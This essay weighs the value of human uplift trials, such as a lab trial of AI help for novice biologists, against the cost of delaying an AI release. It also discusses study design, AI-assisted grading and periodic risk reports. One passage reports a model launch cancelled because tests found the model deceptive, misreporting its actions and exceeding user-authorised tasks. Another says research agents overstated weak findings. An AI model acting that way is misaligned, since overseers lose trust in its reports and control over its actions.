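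*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a much stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims. That makes sense for a literature in which many published findings fail to replicate. But if that level were used to choose safeguards, this trial would have only an 11% chance of detecting a doubling and wouldn't repay its $1.9 million cost even at the switching point.

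The same guidelines also prioritize the size of an effect, with its confidence interval, over a yes-or-no verdict, which gives a developer more to work with. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 27% chance that AI doubles success. If it learns only that a trial like this found no significant difference, it should lower that probability to about 19%. If it learns the counts, four successes in 77 and five in 76, it should lower the probability to about 11%, because those counts are roughly a third as likely if AI doubles success as if AI does nothing.

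### Getting more from the same participants

When few people finish, scoring only the final outcome discards most of what a trial observes, because someone who gets nine tenths of the way counts the same as someone who never starts.

One remedy is to record intermediate steps. For a given odds ratio, an effect is easiest to detect when about half the control group succeeds. If 50% of the control group completes a step, an odds ratio of 2 raises completion to 67%. A trial with 153 people would detect that increase about two thirds of the time, but would detect the same odds ratio on the core sequence about one third of the time. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Their model of how far people progressed put the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

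The 21 steps provide less evidence than 21 separate results would, because anyone who reaches a later step is also counted at every earlier one. A few more people starting a task can therefore raise the counts at every step. Steps are also further from the harm. If AI makes beginners 1.25 times as likely to succeed at one task and doesn't help with the others, it makes them 1.25 times as likely to complete the sequence, which may be well short of dangerous.

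Pooling the tasks is another remedy. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that assumes AI has similar but not identical effects on each task, so evidence about one task helps estimate the effects on the others. The model estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and a 78% probability that AI helped at all.

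The AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence in the raw data but better in the pooled model, so the comparison depends heavily on whether pooling was right. Pooling seems reasonable to me, since five tasks contain much more information than nine successes. But the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished and after comparing several models. A developer commissioning a new trial can remove that doubt by specifying the pooled model beforehand. Even then the estimate would be imprecise, since both intervals include a doubling.

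A trial can also stop early once no remaining result could change the decision. This works best when participants arrive in waves. The plan has to account for repeated testing, because a team that tests at the 5% level five times has about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. Active Site could not easily have stopped early, since it assigned all 153 people in one batch and they worked through the same eight weeks. Stopping early would not have saved much money either, because most of the cost is in preparation.

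### Errors that more participants don't cure

Enrolling more people makes a trial's estimate more precise but doesn't correct flaws in its design, so a badly designed trial of 10,000 people can give a precise but wrong answer.

Participants may not know how to get help from a model. Use of AI in the Active Site trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of text that models process), and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped them find out what was going wrong. If 40% of the AI group in the invented trial gets nothing from the models, a true doubling looks like a rise from 6.6% to 10.6%, and the detection rate falls from 39% to 22%.

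It isn't certain that a lack of skill with AI held back Active Site's participants. Those who used AI more or uploaded more pictures did no better at cell culture. But heavy use is a poor measure of skill, because people who are stuck also ask more questions.

Controls may use AI anyway. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted using it in at most a quarter of their sessions, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. The share could be much larger in a study done at home. If 20% of the hypothetical controls had the full benefit of AI, the detection rate would fall from 39% to 28%. Paskov and colleagues collected several defences, including locked-down laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and a post-study amnesty that lets people admit to cheating without losing their pay.

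The models may change during a study. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in the AI group got each model on the same day, so the comparison with the internet-only group stayed fair, but the result describes a mixture of models rather than any single one. Unannounced changes are worse. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed the same model starting to refuse far more requests, and had no way to go back to the earlier version. A developer that commissions a trial of its own model can freeze a copy, which outside researchers usually can't do.

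A trial can also miss dangers on routes it doesn't test. Active Site's trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it gave people the tasks separately instead of asking them to carry out one project from start to finish. AI might help most with the parts the trial left out. Suppose the invented developer thinks there is a 70% chance that a dangerous model's danger would show up on the tested route. A study that detects 80% of the dangers on that route detects only 57.5% of dangerous models overall (0.7 × 0.8, plus a false alarm on 5% of the rest). If the model has a 25% chance of being dangerous, the study's value falls from $11.25 million to $7.9 million.

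Expectations, which can change how hard people try, are harder to quantify. In this trial, AI users became less confident in their tools between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The effects of these errors multiply, so a trial with unskilled users, leaky controls and a single route might have a nominal detection rate of 80% but a real one of 40%. The developer should use the lower number in its calculation. Most of these errors also bias the result towards too little uplift, and the developer should allow for that when interpreting a reassuring result.

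### What a trial costs

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, reports in a post for METR that it cost $1.9 million. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so a large trial costs about as much as a leading benchmark. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on a new model for very little money, but Righetti argues that models outperform experts on most benchmarks within months, which brings the cost per useful year of a benchmark much closer to that of a trial.

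He thinks money is not the main obstacle. Setting up the trial took a team of four more than a year. They had to design and test the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit 153 people and run a laboratory five days a week. Few teams can do this, though he expects a second trial to go faster.

As Righetti says, most of the costs are fixed, and adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. But if everyone can use both models, the trial measures the effect of having both and doesn't show which one helped. A developer that wants to know about its own model needs a separate group for it. That group can share the existing controls, so adding it takes about 77 more people instead of 153.

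Participants' pay adds to the cost. Active Site paid by the hour, and participants attended an average of 37 sessions each. At $15 an hour, the Massachusetts minimum wage, their pay would total about $340,000. Recruiting the 350 more people needed to detect a doubling would add nearly $800,000 in pay at that rate, plus the cost of extra laboratory space, materials and supervision. The larger trial could still be worth the money. At a probability of 25%, raising the detection rate from 39% to 80% increases the study's value to the invented developer from $5.1 million to $11.25 million.

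### Description or statistical power

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. All ten attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with o1 and three without it had finished.

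Chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large about one time in four. If AI really had raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a study with five people in each group would have found a significant difference only about 14% of the time.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that it doesn't make sense for uplift studies to seek statistical power, because people vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use the model, where they go wrong, and what happens next. In an earlier version of their study, volunteers used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. A success rate would not have revealed this problem. It suggests that, as a safeguard, models should refuse to give detailed instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

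The transcripts of the Active Site trial are the best evidence on their side. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, which found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, had already told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Many people had assumed that beginners failed because they lacked hands-on laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't supply. If that were the whole explanation, the result would hold for later models too. But if bad advice was part of the problem, the result goes out of date as the advice improves, and Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those of mid-2025. This matters to a developer that wants to use the 2025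 trial as evidence about a newer model, and it couldn't have been learned from the success rates alone.

But a description, like a success rate, has value only if some decision depends on it. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that uplift studies do not currently feed a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer. That is probably right for a government laboratory exploring the subject. A developer choosing between ordinary and strong safeguards does face such a decision, and a detailed description of ten people can't show whether the success rate is above or below 25%.

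Their rule for study size shows the gap. They suggest making the treatment group about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the study needs about 100 people, with the aim of catching successes that occur only about 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is 63%. Even if one occurs, the developer won't know whether it would have happened without AI. The rule also doesn't account for how much harm a missed danger would cause.

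The two views also differ about how hard the task should be. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a procedure that almost nobody in the control group can complete, and thought their own was too easy. Active Site's procedure was so hard that hardly anyone finished it, and the trial therefore lost most of its statistical power. Both views can be right, depending on how much AI helps. If AI raises the success rate from 1% to 20%, a very hard task is ideal, and a trial of 153 people will almost certainly detect the change. If AI multiplies a small chance of success by only 1.5 or 2, a trial with a very hard task is likely to miss the effect. Since a developer seldom knows which to expect, the steps within the task should range from easy to very hard.

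I think recording where people get stuck belongs in a pilot, before the study that is powered to detect an effect. Active Site's biggest mistake was assuming that 18.8% of its controls would succeed when 6.6% did, and its team now recommends larger pilots to get such numbers right. A pilot with observers is a good way to estimate these rates, and it can also show which steps are worth measuring. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose working in a similar order, by running a few large studies, identifying exactly where AI helps, and turning those points into automated tests that anyone can run on later models.

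### When experts have to grade the work

A machine could measure most of the outcomes in the Active Site trial, but expert-graded studies tend to be harder to design. Righetti expects studies of expert teams working on novel weapons to be much more difficult than his own, because experts are scarce and there is no agreed measure of success for new research.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a way round part of this problem. Many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI will soon carry out AI research, but most tests of that ability use narrow tasks that a computer can score. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. They gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model,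 a computing budget, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as if for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but reviewers confidently rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found the same faults when they repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

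One strength of the design is that the agent couldn't look up the answer, because nobody had published it. Another is that the reviewers had spent months on the same question. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the paper, and they may have preferred their own approach. Either bias could lead them to reject good work, which would lower the study's chance of detecting a capability that exists. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and have released reviews and other materials for other specialists to check.

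Two papers is also a very small sample. If agents could do publishable work on 90% of such questions, both papers would fail only 1% of the time, so the study is strong evidence against a success rate that high. If agents could do it on a third of them, both would fail 44% of the time, so a developer worried about agents that succeed occasionally has learned little. Running each agent cost little, but the study was limited because every review took days of an expert's time.

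### Combining cheap grades with expert grades

The agents had asked AI reviewers for comments while writing. Over dozens of revisions, those reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. This suggests a cheaper design in which an AI grader scores everything and experts score only a random sample.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, work out how to combine the two without taking on the AI grader's mistakes. Simplified, their estimate is

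estimate = E − β(A_sample − A_all)

- E is the experts' average grade on the sample.
- A_sample is the AI grader's average on the same sample.
- A_all is the AI grader's average on everything.
- β measures how closely the two kinds of grade move together.

Suppose there are 1,000 answers and experts grade a random 100 of them, passing 40%. The AI grader passes 60% of those 100 but only 55% of the full 1,000, so the sample was apparently slightly better than the full set, by 5 points on the AI grader's scale. If β is 0.8, the estimate for all 1,000 answers is 40 − 0.8 × 5 = 36%. The AI grader is far too lenient, but its leniency raises both of its averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Cheap, biased grades can therefore make the estimate more precise without biasing it, provided that the experts' sample is random.

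The gain in precision, compared with using the expert grades alone, is

gain = 1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²)

where π is the share of the work that experts grade and R² is the share of the variation in expert grades that the cheap grades explain. If the AI grader is useless, R² is zero and the gain is 1. On eight standard benchmarks Zhang, Lyu and colleagues measured gains of between 2.73 and 11.03 times.

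A developer shouldn't expect that much, because those benchmarks mostly contain questions with definite answers, which AI graders can often judge correctly. AI graders will probably do worse on a plan for a biological experiment, where the fault may be one missing detail. The next table shows how many expert grades the developer would need to match the precision of 300 expert grades used alone. It assumes 1,000 pieces of work and a cost of $500 per expert grade.

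| Invented example: variation the AI grader explains (R²) | Expert grades needed | Cost of expert grading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | $150,000 |
| 20% | 255 | $127,500 |
| 50% | 176 | $88,000 |
| 80% | 79 | $39,500 |

In an uplift trial, the developer should have experts check a random sample from each group and use each sample to correct the AI grades for that group. AI graders tend to give higher scores to writing like their own, and the group with AI will hand in more of it. Separate corrections remove this bias, which could otherwise show up as uplift.

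This method saves experts' time but doesn't reduce the number of participants needed. Even if experts graded every plan, a trial with 100 people would still have only 100 participants. It also can't correct the experts' mistakes, because it treats their grades as correct.

### Comparing designs

The invented developer can now compare the cost, detection rate and false-alarm rate of each design. It considers a trial the size of Active Site's with either a strict or a loose cut-off, a trial of 500 people for $3.5 million, and the computer-based study from the earlier example, which costs $0.3 million.

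| Invented example: design | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Value minus cost at p = 10% ($M) | At 25% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, 153 people, strict cut-off | 39% | 5% | −0.5 | 3.2 | −1.9 |
| Laboratory trial, 153 people, loose cut-off | 76% | 25% | −1.9 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Laboratory trial, 500 people | 80% | 5% | 0.4 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Computer-based study | 90% | 45% | −0.3 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

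The large trial is the best choice at 25% and the only one worth buying at 10%, where a false alarm is the main danger. At 40%, the computer-based study is best because it is cheap and good at clearing harmless models. The trial most like the published one, with 153 people and the conventional cut-off, ranks last or nearly last in each column.

The developer can also run two studies in sequence. It starts with a probability of 25% and runs the computer-based study first. If beginners show no large gain, its probability falls to about 6%, and it releases the model with ordinary safeguards without paying for a laboratory trial. If they do, its probability rises to 40% and it commissions the large trial. On average this plan costs $2.3 million and is worth $8.2 million after costs, compared with $3.5 million and $7.8 million for going straight to the large trial. The advantage is small and depends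 on the two studies making errors independently. The comparison also leaves out the months between the first result and the second.

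## Decide whether to hold the release while the study runs

While a study runs, the developer can hold the finished model until the result arrives, or release it now and change the safeguards later if necessary. Holding protects people from a model that may be dangerous, but it costs the developer money and keeps a better tool from users. The right choice depends mostly on how much the developer and users lose from each month of delay and on whether the developer can undo the release.

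### What a month of delay costs

The most obvious cost is to the developer, because a new model earns most while it is ahead of its rivals, and leads have become short. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI notes that no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. In his post for METR, Righetti says that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, and that four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. A company that held back a leading model for the trial's eight weeks would, at the median, have released it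 after another company had taken the lead.

These figures overstate the cost of delay. A model still brings in revenue after it drops to second place, because customers don't switch suppliers every time the lead changes, and a company's model can lose the lead to that company's next model. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to sales.

Users also lose out during a hold, but only on the new model's improvement over what they can already use. A biologist who waits two months for a new model still has the old one and can probably buy access to a competitor's.

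The developer should therefore be careful about counting its own lost revenue, because if a customer signs up with a rival, the rival gains most of what the developer loses. D, the expected harm from a dangerous model, counts harm to everyone, so a developer that wants to count the cost of delay the same way should leave out money that only moves between companies. Suppose delay costs the invented developer $10 million a month, of which $8.5 million is profit that goes to rivals and $1.5 million is benefit that users lose. A government weighing the delay would count only the $1.5 million, although the company would lose the full $10 million.

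The last factor is the chance that someone else releases the same capability anyway. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. The gap may be smaller still on one test of practical virology, where the open-weight model Beam scored as well on the text-only questions as GPT-5.5 did on the full set.

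If attackers can get equal help elsewhere, holding the model back or filtering it prevents less harm. Suppose half of the people who might misuse the invented model would use a rival's instead. D falls from $100 million to $50 million, the switching point rises from 25% to 50%, and a study at p = 0.25 is worth $3.25 million instead of $11.25 million. Rivals therefore weaken the case for both the study and delay.

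A developer should be slow to accept this argument about itself, for two reasons. The index measures general ability, so an open model that matches a closed one on average may still be worse at biology, perhaps because its makers removed dangerous material from the training data. Every company can also make the same argument. If two companies have equally dangerous models and each expects the other to release, each can say that its own release adds almost no harm. Both then release, and the full $100 million of expected harm follows, though neither company's estimate includes it.

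### A release that OpenAI gave up

Companies sometimes accept delay. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for October after internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company will investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

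OpenAI acted on a bad result it already had from its own tests, with no human study involved. That is easier than holding a model for two months because a result might turn out badly. The faults also made the model a worse product, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its work, so shelving it cost OpenAI less than shelving a model that customers would have liked. The case shows that a leading company will sometimes accept the cost of delay, but it is weak evidence that a company would do so to wait for a trial.

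### Comparing the timings

Suppose p = 0.25 for the invented developer, and its model will be in use for six months. The $1.9 million study takes two months, and its EVSI would be the $11.25 million calculated earlier if the result were available on the first day. Delaying the release costs $10 million a month. The harm and the cost of safeguards build up evenly over the six months, and the developer can change the safeguards overnight.

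If the developer holds the release and the six months simply start later, the result serves the whole period, but the developer pays for the study and for two months of delay:

11.25 − 1.9 − 20 = −$10.65 million

If it releases the model and runs the study alongside, the result serves only the last four of the six months:

11.25 × 4/6 − 1.9 = $5.6 million

Both figures are relative to releasing the model without a study.

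| Invented example: plan | Value of the result ($M) | Price of the study ($M) | Cost of delay ($M) | Net ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, no study | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold for two months, then release | 11.25 | 1.9 | 20 | −10.65 |
| Release now, study alongside | 7.5 | 1.9 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Release now, one-year study | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | −1.9 |

Holding is better than studying alongside when the extra value of having the result from the start is more than the cost of delay. If V is the value of the result, T the service period, t the length of the study and c the monthly cost of delay, that means

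ct < V × t/T, or c < V/T

The length of the study doesn't affect whether holding is better, provided that the study is shorter than the service period. Holding is better if a month of delay costs less than the result is worth per month of service, which here is $11.25 million/6, or about $1.9 million. If delay costs the developer $10 million a month, it should clearly release the model and run the study alongside. A government that agrees with the developer on every fact about the model, but counts only the $1.5 million a month lost by users, would prefer to hold, because holding then nets $6.35 million against $5.6 million for releasing.

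A hold may also shorten the service period instead of moving it, if the next model arrives on a fixed date. The possibly dangerous model then spends two fewer months on the market, which avoids about $8.3 million of expected loss from misuse and safeguards. With delay still at $10 million a month, the hold nets −$6.1 million instead of −$10.65 million. But losing two months of access hurts users more than getting the same access two months late, so the monthly cost of delay should be higher in this case. Above about $12.3 million a month, the hold loses more than $10.65 million.

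Each month that a study takes while the model is on sale costs about $1.9 million in lost value, so the developer should pay up to that much to get the answer a month sooner. This affects the choice of design. Without counting time, the 500-person laboratory trial beat the computer-based study at 25%. If the laboratory trial takes two months and the computer-based study two weeks, the order reverses:

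| Invented example: design, run alongside the release | Result arrives after | Net value, ignoring time ($M) | Net value, counting time ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, 500 people | 2 months | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Computer-based study | 2 weeks | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Computer-based study, then the laboratory trial if beginners gain a lot | 2 weeks, then 2½ months | 8.2 | 6.1 |

Running the laboratory trial second still adds something, but only about $0.2 million.

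Two months is also optimistic, since Active Site's team spent more than a year preparing its trial. The result will arrive too late to help unless the developer has designed the tasks and found a laboratory before the model is finished.

A study that takes a year has no value for this model, because a newer one will have replaced it by then. The study can help only with later models, and how much depends on how quickly models change. Suppose that a dangerous model never has a harmless successor, and that each harmless model has some chance of being followed by a dangerous one. If that chance is 5%, a result that arrives as the second successor launches is worth $5.7 million for deciding on that successor's safeguards. If the chance is 10%, the result is worth only $0.4 million, because even after a reassuring finding about a model two generations back, the developer would still put the probability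 that the new model is dangerous at about 24%, barely below the switching point.

Open-weight rivals can also shorten the period in which a study's result is useful. If an open model with the same dangerous ability will appear four months after the release, safeguards on the closed model protect hardly anyone after that. A result that arrives in the second month can then inform two months of decisions instead of four, and running the study alongside the release has a net value of about $1.9 million instead of $5.6 million.

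### When the release can't be undone

So far we have assumed that the developer can reverse a release, but a company that publishes a model's weights can't, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. A study that runs alongside such a release has no value for the release decision, because its results come too late to change it, and the developer that pays for the study loses $1.9 million.

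If the developer holds the release, the study's result keeps its full value of $11.25 million. That value covers the study's $1.9 million price and two months of delay if each month of delay costs less than (11.25 − 1.9)/2, or about $4.7 million. When delay costs $3 million a month, a developer should wait if it can't reverse the release, and otherwise should release and run the study at the same time.

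Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general principle for land in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974). They considered whether to build on a wild area when people will later know more about what it is worth. Building can't be undone, but if the area stays wild for now, people can still build later. Arrow and Fisher showed that even someone who cares only about averages should demand more from building now than a simple comparison of expected benefits suggests, because building destroys the chance to use what people learn later. They called the value of that chance quasi-option value. For a developer about to publish weights, it is the $11.25 million that the result would be worth.

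The value of holding a release depends on learning something in the meantime. If nobody runs a study, and nothing else will reveal whether the model is dangerous, waiting two months only makes the release two months later. A company that says it is delaying a release out of caution should be able to say what it expects to find out.

"The Option Value of Delay in Health Technology Assessment" (2008), by Simon Eckermann and Andrew Willan, analyzes this choice in medicine. A health service considering a promising but uncertain treatment can adopt it without a trial, delay it while a trial runs, or adopt it and run the trial at the same time. Eckermann and Willan showed that the option value of waiting can be estimated as the trial's expected value of sample information (EVSI). If adoption is irreversible, delaying for a trial is better than adopting without one when the EVSI exceeds the trial's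 costs plus the value patients lose by waiting for the treatment. If adoption is reversible, adopting the treatment while the trial runs may be best. But any cost of reversing makes that plan less valuable, because reversal is worthwhile less often and saves less when it is.

Switching costs also affect which safeguards the invented developer should use while it waits. At p = 0.25, ordinary and strong safeguards have the same expected loss. But suppose customers build products on the less restricted model, so that adding strong safeguards later would cost $5 million in refunds and broken products, while removing them later would cost nothing. If the developer starts with ordinary safeguards, it has a 24% chance of having to pay the $5 million. It should therefore start with strong safeguards, which are cheaper to undo. This holds whenever p is above about 0.21, whereas the switching point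 without a study is 0.25.

Even if a company controls its model and can add the filters later, an attacker who got useful advice in the first two months still has it. The invented example allows for this by counting no benefit from the study in the months before its result.

A developer that plans to publish weights can also reduce the cost of waiting by selling access to the model on its own servers during the study and publishing the weights afterwards. Suppose this cuts the net cost of delay from $10 million a month to $3 million, after allowing for misuse in the meantime. Waiting then nets 11.25 − 1.9 − 6, or about $3.4 million, instead of losing more than $10 million.

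Sequential trials can also shorten the wait, because they can stop early once the answer is clear enough. But when each result takes a long time, people who have already enrolled still cost money after the decision to stop. In "A Bayesian Decision Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response" (2017), Stephen Chick, Martin Forster and Paolo Pertile show that the best plan may be no trial, a trial of fixed size, or a trial that can stop early, depending on the expected benefit and the length of the delay.

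Laboratory trials of AI are slow to produce results. If the invented developer splits its participants into three two-month waves and starts a new wave every three weeks, the other two will already be under way when the first finishes, so stopping then saves little. If it waits for each wave to finish before starting the next, it can stop early, but a trial that needs all three waves will take six months, the model's whole service period. A fixed trial in one batch, which is what Active Site ran, is probably the better design for a question this urgent. Sequential designs suit computer-based studies, where a participant finishes in a few days.

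### When the stakes favour holding

The conclusion that the developer should release the model while the study runs depends on the invented prices. In the version of the example where D is $10 billion and p is 10%, keeping the model from the general public costs $150 million over six months, or $25 million a month. Without a study, the developer would hold the model back, because releasing it with strong safeguards has an expected loss of $220 million.

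| Invented example: D = $10 billion, p = 10% | First two months ($M) | Last four months ($M) | Study ($M) | Total loss ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back throughout, no study | 50 | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| Release with strong safeguards, study alongside | 73 | 51 | 1.9 | 126 |
| Hold while the study runs, then decide | 50 | 51 | 1.9 | 103 |

Holding the release during the study is now the best plan, although each month of delay costs two and a half times as much as in the first version. The developer would have held the model back without the study, so the study gives it a chance to release sooner. A company in this position has no commercial reason to oppose the study and should want it to finish quickly.

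To tell which case it is in, the developer can compare the cost of a month's delay with the expected loss from a month of release under its best available safeguards. In this version, the delay costs $25 million and the expected loss is about $37 million. In the first version, the figures were $10 million and about $4 million. D could well be off by a factor of ten, which could reverse the comparison. A developer that can't tell which figure is larger has a reason to consider a compromise, such as releasing the model only to customers whose identity it has checked.

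### Trials twice a year

Righetti concludes from the mismatch between trials and launches that a trial for every release isn't feasible. He proposes running large trials on their own schedule, about twice a year at first and more often later, each covering several models. Developers would still benchmark every model, and the trials would show whether people are still interpreting the results correctly. He suggests that if evidence were needed constantly, a trial could keep recruiting new participants and track how they perform as new models come out.

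The previous trial then gives the developer its starting probability for the next model, and the cheap tests show how far that model has moved. Suppose a study of one model finds no uplift, which lowers the probability from 25% to about 7%. The next table shows how that probability changes over the following releases, again assuming that dangerous models don't have harmless successors.

| Invented example: chance that a harmless model's successor is dangerous | Studied model | First successor | Second successor | Third successor |
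|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 7% | 11% | 16% | 20% |
| 10% | 7% | 16% | 24% | 32% |
| 20% | 7% | 25% | 40% | 52% |

If each release has a 5% chance of crossing the line, the trial's reassuring result holds for at least three more models. At 10%, the third successor is above the switching point and needs strong safeguards or a new trial. At 20%, the first successor is already above it. Benchmarks can help developers choose among these rates. If a new model scores about the same as the studied one on practical problems and agent tasks, the chance that it has crossed the line is small. If it scores much higher, the old trial is weak evidence about it, and the developer shouldn't wait for the next scheduled trial. A saturated benchmark can't help with this, because large and small improvements both produce scores near the top.

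A finding of uplift stays valid much longer than a reassuring one. If the study had found uplift, the probability of uplift would be 84% for the studied model and at least that high for every successor. Repeating the study every six months is therefore mainly useful for checking whether a reassuring result still holds.

If a two-month trial starts every six months and covers only models available at its start, the result for a model released at a random time arrives two to eight months after release, or five on average. A model used for six months would therefore spend most of that time without a result. This delay is tolerable only because the trial also informs decisions about later models and the developer can add safeguards in the meantime.

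Righetti limits the proposal to releases that the company can meaningfully reverse. If a later trial shows that a closed model's safeguards are too weak, the company can tighten them, and a few months of higher risk may be acceptable if misuse is unlikely. He says this reasoning fails if the release can't be rolled back, the stakes between trials are intolerably high, or the next trial is too far away. Open weights are an example of the first, and the $10 billion version of the invented example shows how the second can arise even for a closed model. Both situations call for a study before release, and the half-yearly schedule would put one there only by chance.

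He also advises companies to start building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and he distinguishes when a company should start from when the safeguards must work reliably. Recent classifiers for chemical and biological risks probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts after a bad result will be late.

In the invented example, whether the study is worth buying depends on when the developer builds the safeguards. Suppose strong safeguards cost $20 million, of which $5 million is engineering and $15 million is refused requests. If the developer waits for the result and then needs three months to build the safeguards, only one month of service is left when they are ready, and the study loses about $1 million after costs. If the developer builds them first, releases the model with them on and relaxes them after a reassuring result, the study gains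 about $3.1 million. That is less than the $5.6 million in the simpler calculation, because the developer now pays for the engineering whatever the study finds.

These figures leave out another benefit of early safeguards. Righetti expects stress tests and customer complaints to help developers reduce wrongful refusals, which lowers S for every later model. But a company that has already built its safeguards and put up with the complaints may see little reason to run a trial that could only lead it to remove them. It would still have a reason if its refusals are expensive, and $15 million in lost work every six months seems expensive enough.

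### Anthropic's periodic risk reports

Anthropic has made a related change by publishing Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, as set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Each report covers all its publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. It describes the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risk, and it reviews decisions made since the last report. Anthropic still publishes a system card for each release. It also analyses a model's risks when it releases one it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones.

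Anthropic had already begun to allow more time for testing. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. The extra days improved the tests by letting staff draw out more of the model's capabilities, and the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The late test was a small case of trading delay for information, and the information was probably worth the three days.

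Like Righetti's schedule, periodic reports let one careful piece of work serve several models, but Anthropic doesn't promise a human study for each report. A report can draw on whatever evidence exists, including a trial of an older model, so a company could publish one every three months without learning anything new about uplift. The two work well together if the developer times a trial to finish shortly before a report is due, since the trial then has a deadline and its result can inform a decision.

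The objections are mostly about what happens between reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that three to six months is a long time when new models arrive every two months. He also says that the policy has no gate that a model must pass before release, and that outside reviewers will see the reports too late. Under the policy, the company asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. The policy requires an external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits a lot of important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. By the time the reviewers publish, customers may have been using the model for months.

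thezvi became less worried on learning that the reports come on top of the assessments made at each release. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, regards it as an advantage that a report can't block anything, and thezvi accepts that this makes candour more likely. Someone who knows that an alarming sentence will stop a launch has a reason to soften it. That is a good argument for keeping some reports free of consequences, but it leaves the question of what does have consequences. thezvi's answer is that the reader has to trust Anthropic's other decisions, because the company judges for itself whether its argument for safety is strong enough.

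In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund make a stronger objection to a change that came with the reports. The earlier policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable, and the new one dropped that. They think this makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a signal that others would notice, because it would have required a sacrifice. A report that calls the risk too high while defending the release won't have the same effect. Anthropic will also mostly be "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals and decides what to leave out.

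They nevertheless ended with a more favourable view than they started with. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. The old policy allowed weaker measures if rivals were lax, and it discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have brought expensive safeguards or a halt. The new reports cover internal models, which can be dangerous before any release, and Anthropic hasn't lowered its existing safeguards.

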